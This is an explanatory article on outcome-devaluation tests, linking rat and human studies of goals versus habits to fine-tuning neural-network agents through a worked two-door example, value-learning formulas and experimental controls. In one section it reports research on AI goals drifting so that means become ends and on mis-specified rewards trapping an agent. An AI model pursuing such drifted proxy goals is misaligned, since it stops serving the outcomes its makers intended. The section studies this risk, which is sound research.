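# Devaluing an Outcome by Fine-Tuning and Testing the Actions That Lead to It

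## What does it mean to devalue an outcome by further training?

Outcome devaluation is a test from the psychology of learning. An experimenter teaches an animal or a person an action that produces some outcome, makes the outcome less valuable, and then checks whether the subject still performs the action. The test distinguishes goal-directed actions from habits, which look alike while the outcome is still valuable. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, define a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. A situation triggers a habit, and the subject carries it out regardless of the outcome's current value. Devaluing the outcome should therefore weaken a goal-directed action but not a habit.

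Researchers can run the same test on an artificial neural network using weight-update devaluation, which lowers the outcome's value by training the network further on the outcome alone. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) outline one such experiment in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*. An agent learns responses that earn rewards, the experimenter sets an outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, and the agent then responds without feedback. It is easy to see whether the agent drops the response but much harder to work out why, because the training that lowered the value also changed the network being tested.

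### Two doors and two boxes

Suppose an agent, here a program that acts and receives the consequences, starts each episode in a room with two doors. Action A leads to room 1, where the agent opens a box and gets outcome O1. Action B leads to room 2, where it opens a box and gets outcome O2. The episode ends after the agent gets either outcome.

A reward is the number the agent receives from the training process after each step. At first, O1 gives a reward of 4, O2 gives 2, and every other step gives 0. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. π(A) is the probability that the agent picks A in the start room.

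Value differs from reward. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the value of an action as the sum of future rewards to expect if the agent takes that action in that state. Going through door A earns nothing, yet its value is 4, because the box comes next. In so short an episode the value of A is simply

$$Q(A) = P(O1 \mid A)\, r(O1) + P(O2 \mid A)\, r(O2),$$

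where P is the probability that the outcome follows and r is its reward. The P terms describe the contingency, meaning the learned relation between an action and the outcome it produces. In the two-room case the contingency is perfect: O1 always follows A and never follows B. Devaluation changes r(O1) and leaves the P terms alone.

An agent that stores contingency and reward separately can recompute Q(A) when either changes. Some agents store only Q(A). As Drummond and Niv point out, such an agent has no record of how much each outcome contributed to that value, so it has no obvious way to update Q(A) when it learns something new about O1.

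In a neural network, everything the agent has learned, including its policy and values, is stored in the weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, rather than in a table. Many of the same weights help compute what the agent does in all three rooms. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a narrower set of data. Fine-tuning on room 1 therefore also adjusts weights that the agent uses in the start room.

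### The procedure

1. **Train both routes.** The agent tries A and B until it has learned what each leads to and reliably prefers A. The experimenter records π(A).
2. **Retrain inside room 1 only.** Every episode now begins in room 1, and opening the box brings 1 instead of 4. The start room, the doors and room 2 never appear.
3. **Freeze the weights and test.** The experimenter puts the agent back in the start room, offers A and B, and gives no reward.

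An agent that combines the old layout with the new reward should switch to B, since A now leads to a reward of 1 and B to a reward of 2. If O1 had fallen only from 4 to 3, A would still be the better door, and even a perfect planner would keep using it. Step 1 also has to cover both routes, because an agent that has never opened the box in room 2 has no reason to go there.

People have done a task with almost exactly this layout. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, had 24 participants play a thief looking for money in a building. From a first location they went left or right, and at the second location they chose between two places to search. The experimenters forced some choices during training so that everyone sampled every option. In the relearning phase, participants visited only the second locations, where in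 half the blocks the amounts had changed so that the other first move was now better. They then chose four times from the first location without learning what they had earned. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 people a longer version with ten states in a virtual bar or apartment. Relearning began in later states, and the test began at the first one.

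*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most similar test for artificial agents, the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. The rewards of 4, 2 and 1 come from this setup, which has two end points instead of two boxes. The reward at one end point drops from 4 to 1, and the agent retrains only in the area around it. Van Seijen and colleagues then trained the agent across the whole environment again and measured how much of that training it needed before it headed for the better end point. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) objected that most algorithms can learn from fresh experience everywhere, so the amount of extra training reveals little about planning. They instead evaluate the agent during the local retraining, with learning switched off while they do so. Their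 version is close to the three steps above, but it scores the average reward from starting points all over the environment rather than the choice at a single fork.

### Why the test is unrewarded and the start room stays out

Both rules stop the agent from finding out directly that A now pays badly.

If the test gave rewards, an agent that went through door A out of habit would open the box, get a reward of 1, and gradually learn to choose A less. After enough rounds it would prefer B, but so would an agent with no record of where A leads. Griffiths and colleagues give this reason for testing rats without reward. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* used both arrangements in one session. For five minutes the lever produced nothing, then for 25 minutes presses again earned the outcome, which gave the rats feedback on its current value. Only the first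 five minutes are an extinction test, in which the learned action is available but no outcome or reward follows.

For a network, an extinction test also requires frozen weights, so that rewards can't retrain them. The test has to withhold the outcome as well, and each trial should start afresh, because many agents carry information from one step to the next outside the weights. A language model does so in its context, the text it is given to read, and Schulz and Scheuber separate states in the context from states in the weights. A model that has just read that its last choice earned a reward of 1 can choose differently next time, even though its weights haven't changed. Musial and colleagues withheld the outcome by ending every test trial before the participant could see whether the path had been a good one.

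The start room stays out of retraining for the same reason. If retraining episodes began there, the agent would sometimes choose A, receive 1, and lower its estimate of A by ordinary trial and error. Van Seijen and colleagues prevented this with a one-way passage, so an agent that started near the altered end point never observed anything beyond that area, whatever it did. In their small grid world, an agent that planned with a learned map headed for the better end point from the first evaluation, while one that learned action values only from experience needed more training across the whole grid. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* applies the same restriction to people, who choose between starting points that they did not revisit while the rewards changed.

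When training networks, it is easy to break the rule that the second phase must leave out the start room. Many reinforcement learning systems keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they continue to train on. If the buffer still holds the step from the start room through door A, the agent can be trained on that step during the second phase even though it never returns to the room. Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. Momennejad and colleagues found that signs of replay in brain activity during rest predicted how far people later changed their choices, so replaying old steps may be one of the ways a learned contingency affects behavior. Still, replaying an action means training on it, so an experimenter should decide beforehand whether the experiment is about replayed actions or actions left out of training. With a language model, a training example that criticizes O1 and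 mentions door A, even in passing, also brings the start room back into training.

### Three explanations for one drop

Say that π(A) was 0.95 before the retraining and is 0.40 after it. At least three things could have happened.

The drop may be downstream sensitivity, meaning that A changed because the agent had learned that A leads to O1, and O1 is now worth less. If the doors had been swapped in the first phase, so that B led to O1, B would have fallen instead. The agent doesn't have to imagine the route step by step to respond this way. Musial and colleagues discuss an intermediate strategy, the successor representation, in which an agent stores how often each later state tends to follow the present one and multiplies those frequencies by the current rewards. Such an agent can respond to a changed reward at the end of a familiar route, but it fails when the route itself has changed.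 Its switch from A to B would still count as downstream sensitivity, since the learned link from A to O1 produced it.

The drop may instead be a direct overwrite, in which training changes π(A) through shared weights or surface resemblance to the training data, regardless of the outcome A leads to. Perhaps the start room and room 1 both have blue walls, and the network has learned to associate blue walls with the bad outcome. Or the update that made opening the box less attractive also changed weights that favour door A. In either case, π(A) would have fallen even if A had led to room 2.

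The network may instead have undergone catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on new data. Retraining in one small area makes this more likely. Wan and colleagues saw it in DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. When they cleared the old experience from its buffer before the local retraining, the agent learned the right reward for the altered target but made badly wrong predictions for the rest of the environment. In the two-room case, an agent that has forgotten which door leads where might choose almost at random, and π(A) would drift from 0.95 towards 0.50 for reasons unrelated to the value of O1.

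Any of the three can produce the 0.55 drop alone, or each can contribute part of it. An unchanged π(A) is also ambiguous. An agent may correctly carry the lower value of O1 back to door A but have forgotten that B leads to a reward of 2, in which case it has no reason to switch. Momennejad and colleagues addressed forgetting and inattention by including blocks in which people went through the same relearning phase with the average rewards unchanged. The counterpart for a network is sham fine-tuning, which matches the real training in format and amount but leaves the outcome's value unchanged. This helps with forgetting but less with a direct overwrite, which needs further controls because the low reward may itself drive the overwriting.

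### Why the reason for the drop matters

An agent that goes to room 1 only for the sake of O1 should stop going when O1 is no longer valuable to it. If it keeps going, it may have come to value being in room 1 for its own sake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this shift intrinsification and lists it as one way an AI system's goals could drift from those its makers intended. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in which a small confusion of this kind does great harm. An agent must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward M, and then spends a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If the reward function mistakenly assigns even M/20 to the intermediate state, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, and the true average reward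 is −1, the worst possible. This result concerns a mistaken reward function and leaves open whether trained networks in fact turn means into ends. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports some evidence against this for language models. Across 20 two-step scenarios, larger models' preferences over intermediate states fitted more closely with what those states lead to. But the study measured these preferences without changing the models' weights, and a model can rank states sensibly and still keep choosing A after fine-tuning has lowered the value of O1.

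### Telling the agent instead

An experimenter could also leave the weights alone and inform the agent that the outcome has changed. The experimenter can write in the prompt that O1 is now worthless, or show the agent that the box in room 1 is empty. Some networks also take a goal input, an extra set of numbers that specifies which outcome to pursue, and the experimenter can change that instead. Schulz and Scheuber allow for telling the agent as an alternative to retraining it. Because the weights stay the same, the network's record of where A leads is intact, and removing the new information restores the original situation exactly. If the agent keeps choosing A after being informed, damage from retraining cannot be the reason.

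Fine-tuning that lowers the value of O1 may also weaken the stored link between A and O1, which the test is meant to measure. Telling the agent that O1 is now worth less shows only whether it can use a message in its context, not whether a value changed in the weights affects the actions that lead to the outcome.

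## How was devaluation through learning tested in animals?

Experimenters commonly make a food less valuable to a rat in one of two ways. They let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test, or they let it eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few such pairings of food and illness, the rat refuses the food. The two methods differ much as telling a network something differs from retraining it.

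Illness is a closer match to weight-update devaluation than satiety is, because the rat learns a new value for the food and carries it into the test. Satiety only changes the rat's current state. *Sex-biased effects of outcome devaluation by sensory-specific satiety on Pavlovian-conditioned behavior* describes taste aversion as semi-permanent and satiety as temporary and reversible. According to *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, a rat that has just eaten its fill needs little or no inference to judge what the food is worth. In that study's illness procedure, however, the test came days after the last pairing and in a different place, so the rat had to infer the food's value from what it had learned earlier. A network with frozen weights is in a similar position, because nothing in the start room indicates that O1 has lost value.

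Devaluing a food by satiety and by taste aversion can have different effects, although researchers often treat the two methods as interchangeable. A cue that signals a particular food normally makes a rat work harder at the action that earns that food. This boost survives a taste aversion, but *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reports that satiety reduced, abolished or even reversed it. Results from satiety experiments may therefore not carry over to devaluation through learning.

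### An aversion to a different food

Adams (1980), in *Post-conditioning devaluation of an instrumental reinforcer has no effect on extinction performance*, trained rats to press a lever for food and then gave them an aversion to that food. In the extinction test, when the lever produced no food, they pressed as much as rats without the aversion. Once the lever produced food again, they pressed less. So the rats had learned the aversion, but it had no detectable effect on their pressing until the food returned.

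Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, found the opposite. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food regardless of what they did. One group then learned an aversion to the earned food, while a control group learned an aversion to the free food. In extinction, the first group pressed the lever less than the control group.

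The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked. Both had been ill, and both had come to dislike a food they knew from the same experiment, so illness, injections or a general wariness of eating can't explain the difference in their behavior.

In the two-room case, the equivalent would be a third outcome that occurs equally often whichever door the agent takes. The experimenter would retrain one copy of the agent on a lower reward for O1 and another on a lower reward for the third outcome. If π(A) fell as far in the second copy as in the first, the drop would not be due to A's link to O1. An agent that becomes reluctant to act after any training on bad outcomes would pass a sham fine-tuning control but fail this one.

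### Two actions, two outcomes

Colwill and Rescorla (1985), in *Postconditioning devaluation of a reinforcer affects instrumental responding*, made the comparison within each rat. They taught each rat two actions, one that earned food pellets and one that earned liquid sucrose, and then paired one of the outcomes with lithium. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that outcome.

Rescorla (1990), in *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature*, repeated the design with outcomes that barely differed. Sixteen thirsty rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain for water, which was slightly bitter after one action and slightly sour after the other. Rescorla then removed the lever and chain, gave the rats the two flavors on separate days, and made the rats ill after one flavor. By the third round, they refused that flavor after a single lick but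 still drank all of the other.

In a ten-minute test without water, the action that had earned the devalued flavor made up 34% of responses, a statistically reliable drop from 50% at the end of training (p < .01). The raw difference between the response rates for the two actions was not statistically reliable, largely because individual rats had started out preferring the lever or the chain. A network may also prefer one door for reasons unrelated to reward, so an experimenter needs its choices from before and after the retraining.

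General sluggishness would have reduced both actions. The result was the same whichever action or flavor was involved, so it can't be due to a lever being easier to give up than a chain. The corresponding step for a network is to swap the doors, so that A leads to O1 in half of the agents and to O2 in the rest. A direct overwrite should lower π(A) in both halves.

The effect was smaller than the one Colwill and Rescorla had found. Rescorla suggested that the two drinks were so similar that the aversion to one spread partly to the other. If a network's outcomes resemble each other, devaluing one could likewise lower the value of both doors, and the experimenter might mistake this for general damage.

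Another experiment in the same paper tried to raise an outcome's value instead of lowering it. Rescorla mixed one flavor with sucrose to make it more attractive, and in the last two of four unrewarded test sessions the rats favored the action that had earned that flavor. An increase is useful evidence because damage and sluggishness don't readily cause one. But Rescorla couldn't verify that the flavor had gained value, and pointed out that getting either flavor for free might have suppressed the action that earned it, with sucrose only reducing the suppression.

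Retraining can also weaken the contingency itself. Rescorla (1996), in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments*, tested how well it survives retraining in rats. Sixteen rats earned pellets with one action and sucrose with another for eight days. For the next eight days, both actions earned a third food, polycose. Rescorla then devalued either pellets or sucrose by making it aversive. The rats still pressed or pulled less when that action had originally earned the devalued food, although it had not produced that food for over a week before devaluation began.

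The old learning might have faded and then recovered during the ten days of devaluation. To check, Rescorla had also trained two other actions, only one of which was rewarded, and had switched which one was rewarded when the polycose phase began. At the test the rats still mostly followed the newer rule, so the old learning probably had not fully returned. A network's contingencies may not be as durable, given what Wan and colleagues saw when DreamerV2 was retrained in one small area. Extra actions of this kind would at least show which phase of training currently governs the network's behavior.

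### Checking that the devaluation worked

When an action does not change, the experimenter has to check whether the outcome really lost value. Adams did this with a rewarded test after extinction. If the rats stop pressing once pressing brings food again, they had acquired the aversion.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, warn against calling an action a habit because devaluation had no effect on it. That conclusion rests on a null result, and the animal might just be confused. In their first experiment, 20 rats had two levers that delivered the same sucrose pellets, and a combination of sound and light indicated which one would be rewarded. Ten rats then learned an aversion to the pellets. These rats pressed as much as the other ten in extinction, but considerably less in the rewarded test.

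Their second experiment made one of the signals unreliable, so that its lever delivered a reward during only half of the presentations. After the aversion, the rats pressed that lever less in extinction but pressed the other as much as before. This is better evidence than a rewarded test alone, because the same devaluation did reduce one action in the same animals. A network that keeps choosing A would be easier to interpret if it had also begun to choose some other untrained action leading to O1 less often.

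Researchers can also check that devaluation worked by measuring consumption. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, gave 20 rats a choice between saccharin water and cocaine, and most of them preferred saccharin. In the ten rats that fell ill after drinking saccharin, intake dropped from 26.9 to 4.3 milliliters over three days. In extinction, these rats still pressed more for saccharin than for cocaine, as did the controls. Without the intake figures, the obvious explanation would have been that the rats had not learned the aversion.

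For a network, the experimenter can put the retrained agent in room 1 and see whether it is less inclined to open the box. After the frozen test, they can switch learning back on, let door A lead to its reward of 1, and confirm that the agent eventually switches to door B. This rewarded check shows that an animal dislikes the food on meeting it again, but not that the dislike was available while the animal stood at the lever with no food in sight, a limitation that turned out to matter in rats.

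### Incentive learning

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which thirsty rats earned sucrose in a single session and became ill straight afterwards. When tested in extinction, they pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again between the illness and the test. Balleine and Dickinson called this incentive learning, meaning that the animal learns what an outcome is worth by consuming it. On their account, illness creates a hidden link between the taste and feeling sick. The value that guides the rat's lever pressing changes only when it next drinks the sucrose and finds it unpleasant.

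Rescorla's results in 1992 and 1994 contradicted this. Rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single pairing of one food with illness, they cut back on the action that had earned that food, without tasting the food again.

A difference in equipment might explain why re-tasting mattered in some experiments but not in Rescorla's. In the chambers where it mattered, a rat pressed the lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the sucrose. Panel pushing, unlike lever pressing, fell without re-tasting. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so the lever press or chain pull was the last such action before the food. Perhaps the need for re-tasting depended on how far an action was from the outcome.

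Balleine and colleagues tested this by training sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order to get a drink. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do the reverse. After 15 sessions with water, they had one session with sucrose. Eight rats received lithium immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sucrose. The extinction test took place the next day.

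The rats in the immediate-illness group performed the later action, the one next to the sucrose, less often than the delayed group did (F(1,14) = 11.9). The F value compares the difference between groups with the variation among rats, and with these group sizes anything above about 4.6 is significant at the 5% level. The groups did not differ on the earlier action (F < 1). The interaction, which tests whether devaluation affected the two actions differently, was significant (F = 5.5).

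This was probably not because the rats hadn't learned the chain. During the sucrose session, they were most likely to perform the later action within two seconds of the earlier one, and the later action did not make the earlier one more likely. Devaluation could also reduce the earlier action. In a subsequent rewarded test, the rats with the aversion performed both actions less as the session went on (F = 13.2 for the difference between groups), with no sign that one fell more than the other.

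In the second experiment, all 16 new rats received lithium immediately. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, eight of them received 30 small servings of sucrose and eight received water. In extinction, the sucrose group performed the earlier action less than the water group did (F = 7.0), but the groups did not differ on the later action (F < 1). Re-tasting is unlikely to have simply strengthened the aversion, because both groups reduced their responding to the same extent when the chain earned sucrose again.

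Groups of eight are small, and an F below 1 is weak evidence that an effect is absent. Still, the results of the two experiments are consistent with each other, since devaluation affected the earlier action only after the rats re-tasted the sucrose. Balleine and colleagues favor a two-process explanation. In their account, the sight of the lever or chain nearest the food comes to signal food, and this alone can invigorate the action. Illness removes this effect without re-tasting. The earlier action depends more on the value learned by consuming the outcome. They cite experiments in which a cue for food increased the action nearest the food but not the one before it. They also consider a simpler possibility, that the earlier action is tied to fainter features of the sucrose, which become aversive only when the rat tastes the whole drink again.

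On either account, a change in the action closest to the outcome is weak evidence that earlier actions have changed too. In the two-room case, the closest action is opening the box, which the retraining changes directly, and choosing door A comes one step earlier. A longer route to O1, with several untrained choices along the way, would show how far back the lower value affects the agent's choices. It would also reveal a misleading success, in which the agent still sets off towards the last room but avoids entering it because it looks like the bad outcome.

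Re-tasting also has a rough counterpart in networks. A network might need further experience before a value stored during retraining affects the choices it learned earlier, and computational accounts of habit suggest why. If an experimenter gives a network more exposure to O1 before the test, a control copy needs equal exposure to something else, just as half the rats got water.

Devaluing a food by satiety still requires some learning. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats to press for a sweet drink while they were not thirsty, then made some of them thirsty. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously had the drink while thirsty. Feeding a rat until it is full may work so readily because it lets the rat taste the food in the same state in which it will be tested.

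### Does longer training produce habits?

When an animal keeps performing an action after its outcome is devalued, the usual explanation is that the animal has repeated the action too often, but the evidence for this is mixed. In early experiments by Adams, Dickinson and others, rats pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training. Many later studies have not found this effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews several in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, including one with two actions and two foods. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, drinking alcohol beforehand still reduced pressing for alcohol after at least 100 training sessions, although individual rats varied. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity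 to Outcome Devaluation* reports insensitivity within a few sessions when the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial.

The evidence in people is weaker still. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that three days of pressing keys for snacks made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) failed to produce such an effect in five experiments. Two of these repeated the snack task. In the others, participants pressed pedals to avoid shocks or loud noises, or pressed keys for coins.

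In the shock experiment, 74 students practiced either 2 or 33 times with each signal before the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist. On average, responses fell by 74% for that wrist and by 2% for the other, and the amount of practice made no significant difference. In the New York version of the snack task, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group 1,897. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. The effect of training came closest to significance in the noise experiment (p = .062), but people with the most practice were, if anything, more flexible than those with a moderate amount.

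Two other teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of longer training in the snack task. Most of their participants barely adjusted their pressing, so they concluded that habits had already formed on the first day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds worth money and told 107 students that one of the pictures would now cost them money. Most stopped pressing for it. Of the 52 people trained for three days, 40 were flexible, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits form immediately and then stay at a maximum.

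The remaining participants, who adjusted less, also gave the devalued picture higher ratings. Across the sample, the rating gap between the two pictures correlated with the change in pressing (ρ = 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations when they reanalyzed the data from both earlier teams. These modest correlations don't rule out habits in some people, but an average drop in value can hide individuals for whom the devaluation failed. Networks trained from different random starting points can also differ, so an experimenter should check the value of O1 in every network before calling any of them habitual.

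A recent rat study suggests that the amount of training can mean more than one thing, such as the number of sessions or the number of rewards earned. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) gave 24 rats 15 sessions with two levers, presented one at a time, one for pellets and the other for sucrose. For half the rats (the fast group), a reward became available every 15 seconds on average, and for the rest (the slow group), every 90 seconds for most of training. By the end, the fast group had earned about 1,400 rewards per rat and the slow group about 470. After lithium devalued one food, the slow group pressed less for it in extinction, when no rewards were given, but the fast group did not. Both groups pressed less for it when tested with rewards.

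The two groups' sensitivity to devaluation did not differ significantly (p = .09), so this is only suggestive evidence of habit in the fast group. The researchers then reversed the totals with new rats, giving 470 rewards at the fast rate and 1,400 at the slow rate. Devaluation reduced pressing overall, and the groups did not differ reliably. If the fast group in the first experiment had formed a habit, doing so apparently required both a high rate of reward and a large number of rewards. An experimenter who compares a briefly trained network with a heavily trained one would need to control the rate and number of rewards, along with how well each network had learned where the doors lead.

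## What does training on the outcome change in the steps that lead to it?

Lowering the reward for O1 can affect whether the agent chooses door A, either through something the agent has stored about the route or through weights it uses in both rooms. The two-room example is small enough to work out by hand for several kinds of agent, and some of them switch doors for reasons unrelated to where A leads.

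Reinforcement learning agents usually discount future rewards, counting them for less the further away they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. Room 1 is worth 4 because the agent opens the box there and gets 4 at once. Door A comes one step earlier, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and door B is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Retraining lowers the value of room 1 from 4 to 1.

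To turn values into choices, suppose the agent follows the softmax rule, a common way of favoring the better option without always taking it:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(A) - Q(B))}}$$

Here β sets how strongly the agent favors the better door. With β = 1.64, π(A) starts at 0.95.

### Stored values and lookahead

Many agents keep a running estimate of each action's value and correct it only after taking that action. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the correction depends on how far the stored value was from the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

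$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. In the first retraining episode the error is 1 − 4 = −3. With α = 0.5, the value of opening the box falls to 2.5, then to 1.75, and continues towards 1. None of these updates involves the start room, so Q(A) stays at 3.6, Q(B) stays at 1.8, and the agent keeps choosing A with probability 0.95.

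Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) report in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that an agent that stores only long-run values must travel from the test state to the altered outcome before it can pass the test. They found no parameter settings that let such an agent pass without doing so, which means a faster learning rate would not help.

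A lookahead agent stores where each door leads and works out the value of A when it chooses. It gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and still 1.8 for B, so it now favors B, and π(A) falls to 0.19.

This agent looks only one step ahead, at the value of the room behind the door, which is enough because the retraining changed that value directly. With a corridor between each door and its room, A is initially worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, B is worth 1.62, and the corridor behind A has a stored value of 3.6. Retraining inside room 1 doesn't change the corridor's stored value, so one step of lookahead still gives 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 for A. The agent has to look two steps ahead to get the right answer, 0.81. Russek and colleagues gave their comparison agent one step of lookahead in a simulated maze, and it still couldn't find the way to a newly rewarded place. The original two-room test therefore can't distinguish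 an agent that plans whole routes from one that only checks the next room.

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, combine the two methods in one agent, which looks ahead a fixed number of steps and uses a stored value for everything beyond them. The simulated agent pressed a lever for a food worth 1, and then they set the food's value to −1. In one version of the test, they stopped all learning after the lever training. This is close to an extinction test with frozen weights, except that they changed the food's value by hand instead of training the agent on it. Devaluation reduced pressing, but the reduction shrank as lever training increased from 1 session to 40.

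Okitsu and Sakai attribute this to a difference in learning speed. The agent learns within a few sessions what follows each press, while its stored long-run value builds up slowly and makes up a growing share of the total. That stored value still counts all future food at its old value. In the two-room case, the episode ends at the box, so nothing lies beyond the lookahead, and an agent of this kind should switch no matter how long it has trained. Studying the effect of long training would require a task that continues after the outcome.

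### Stored counts of future visits

For the successor representation, let M(A, s′) be the number of visits to state s′ that the agent expects after choosing A, with later visits discounted, and let w(s′) be the reward it currently expects there. Then

$$Q(A) = \sum_{s'} M(A,s')\,w(s').$$

For door A, the count is 0.9 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, so before retraining the value of A is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Retraining lowers w(room 1) to 1. When the agent is next in the start room, it computes 0.9 for A and 1.8 for B, the same values the lookahead agent computes. With the corridors in place, the count for room 1 is 0.81, and the agent still switches to B, although one step of lookahead was not enough to produce the switch.

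The successor representation fails on a changed route because some of its counts are out of date. Suppose that O1 still gives 4 and O2 gives 2, but the corridor behind A now leads to room 2 and the corridor behind B leads to room 1. The agent learns this by starting in the corridors, never at the doors. An agent that stores single steps and chains them gets 1.62 for A and 3.24 for B, so it switches to B. An agent that uses the successor representation has new counts for the corridors but old ones for the doors, so it still gets 3.24 for A and keeps choosing it. In maze simulations by Russek and colleagues, an agent of this kind learned about a new barrier while standing next to it, but still headed for the barrier when it was returned to the start. A second version, which recomputed the counts from single steps before each choice, is designed to avoid this.

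Old counts can also make the agent switch when it shouldn't, because they reflect the choices it made before devaluation. Suppose the corridor behind A has a side room with a reward of 3, which the agent always passed by when O1 gave 4. After devaluation, the best plan is still to take door A but then enter the side room, which is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. The stored counts are based on the agent walking on to room 1, so it values A at only 0.81 and chooses B for 1.62. This switch still counts as downstream sensitivity, even though a better planner would have stayed with A. A test is easier to interpret if the route to O1 has no such exits.

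### Replaying the step through door A

An agent that stores only action values can still switch actions if it replays old steps during retraining. Dyna, a family of algorithms that Russek and colleagues describe, adds updates between real experiences. It applies the ordinary TD rule to steps drawn from memory or generated with a learned model of the environment.

Suppose the value of room 1 has already fallen to 1, and the agent replays the old step from the start room through door A. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first replay gives

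$$Q(A) = 3.6 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 3.6) = 2.25,$$

and the second gives 2.25 + 0.5 (0.9 − 2.25) = 1.575. That is below 1.8, so the agent now prefers B, and π(A) has fallen to 0.41. After n replays the value is 0.9 + 2.7 × 0.5ⁿ, which approaches the 0.9 that a lookahead agent computes.

At the test, this agent still only compares two stored numbers. One replay would have left A ahead at 2.25, with π(A) at 0.68, but two replays put B ahead. The agent's ability to reason about consequences is the same in both cases. The result depends on how often the training procedure happened to draw that step from the buffer.

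Some algorithms choose which steps to replay. In prioritized sweeping, the model for Momennejad and colleagues' study of people, a surprising result makes the agent replay the steps that lead to it. The error of −3 in room 1 would put the step through door A near the front of the queue. But replay by itself doesn't change a preference. Under sham fine-tuning, the reward in room 1 is still 4, so each replay moves Q(A) towards 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is already its value. To separate surprise from useful information, Momennejad and colleagues made the rewards fluctuate in half of their blocks, including some in which the averages never changed.

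People may also update the values of earlier choices as soon as they receive a reward. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, analyzed 26 participants who chose between two colored shapes and then made a second choice that could bring a reward. Each color led to its usual second choice in 70% of trials, and the shape made no difference. Participants later rated how likely each shape was to be rewarding. Their ratings depended not only on the reward but also on whether the second choice had been the usual one for that color (F(1,100) = 7.03, p = .010). If participants had simply credited whatever they had last chosen, only the reward should have affected the ratings.

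Further analyses found no sign that participants worked out these values when asked for the rating. People who hadn't been told how the task was structured didn't show the effect. This suggests that knowing a route can change the value of its first step before the next choice comes up, so a person who switches at a test isn't necessarily looking ahead at that moment. However, the study didn't test actions left out of retraining, since everyone made the first choice on every trial.

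In an artificial agent, the experimenter can test whether replay causes the fall in π(A) by deleting from the buffer every step that begins in the start room. In a Dyna agent, they must also stop the learned model from generating such steps. If π(A) still falls, replay isn't responsible.

### Habits that store no value

A stored Q(A) of 3.6 is out of date but still an estimate of reward. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, argue that habits may involve no such estimate. Their habitual agent repeats whatever it has often done in a given situation, regardless of the result. In a simple version, the strength of the habit moves towards 1 each time the agent takes door A and towards 0 each time it takes another door. If the agent chooses A 95% of the time, the strength settles at around 0.95. This rule doesn't include reward, so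 lowering the reward for O1 can't affect it.

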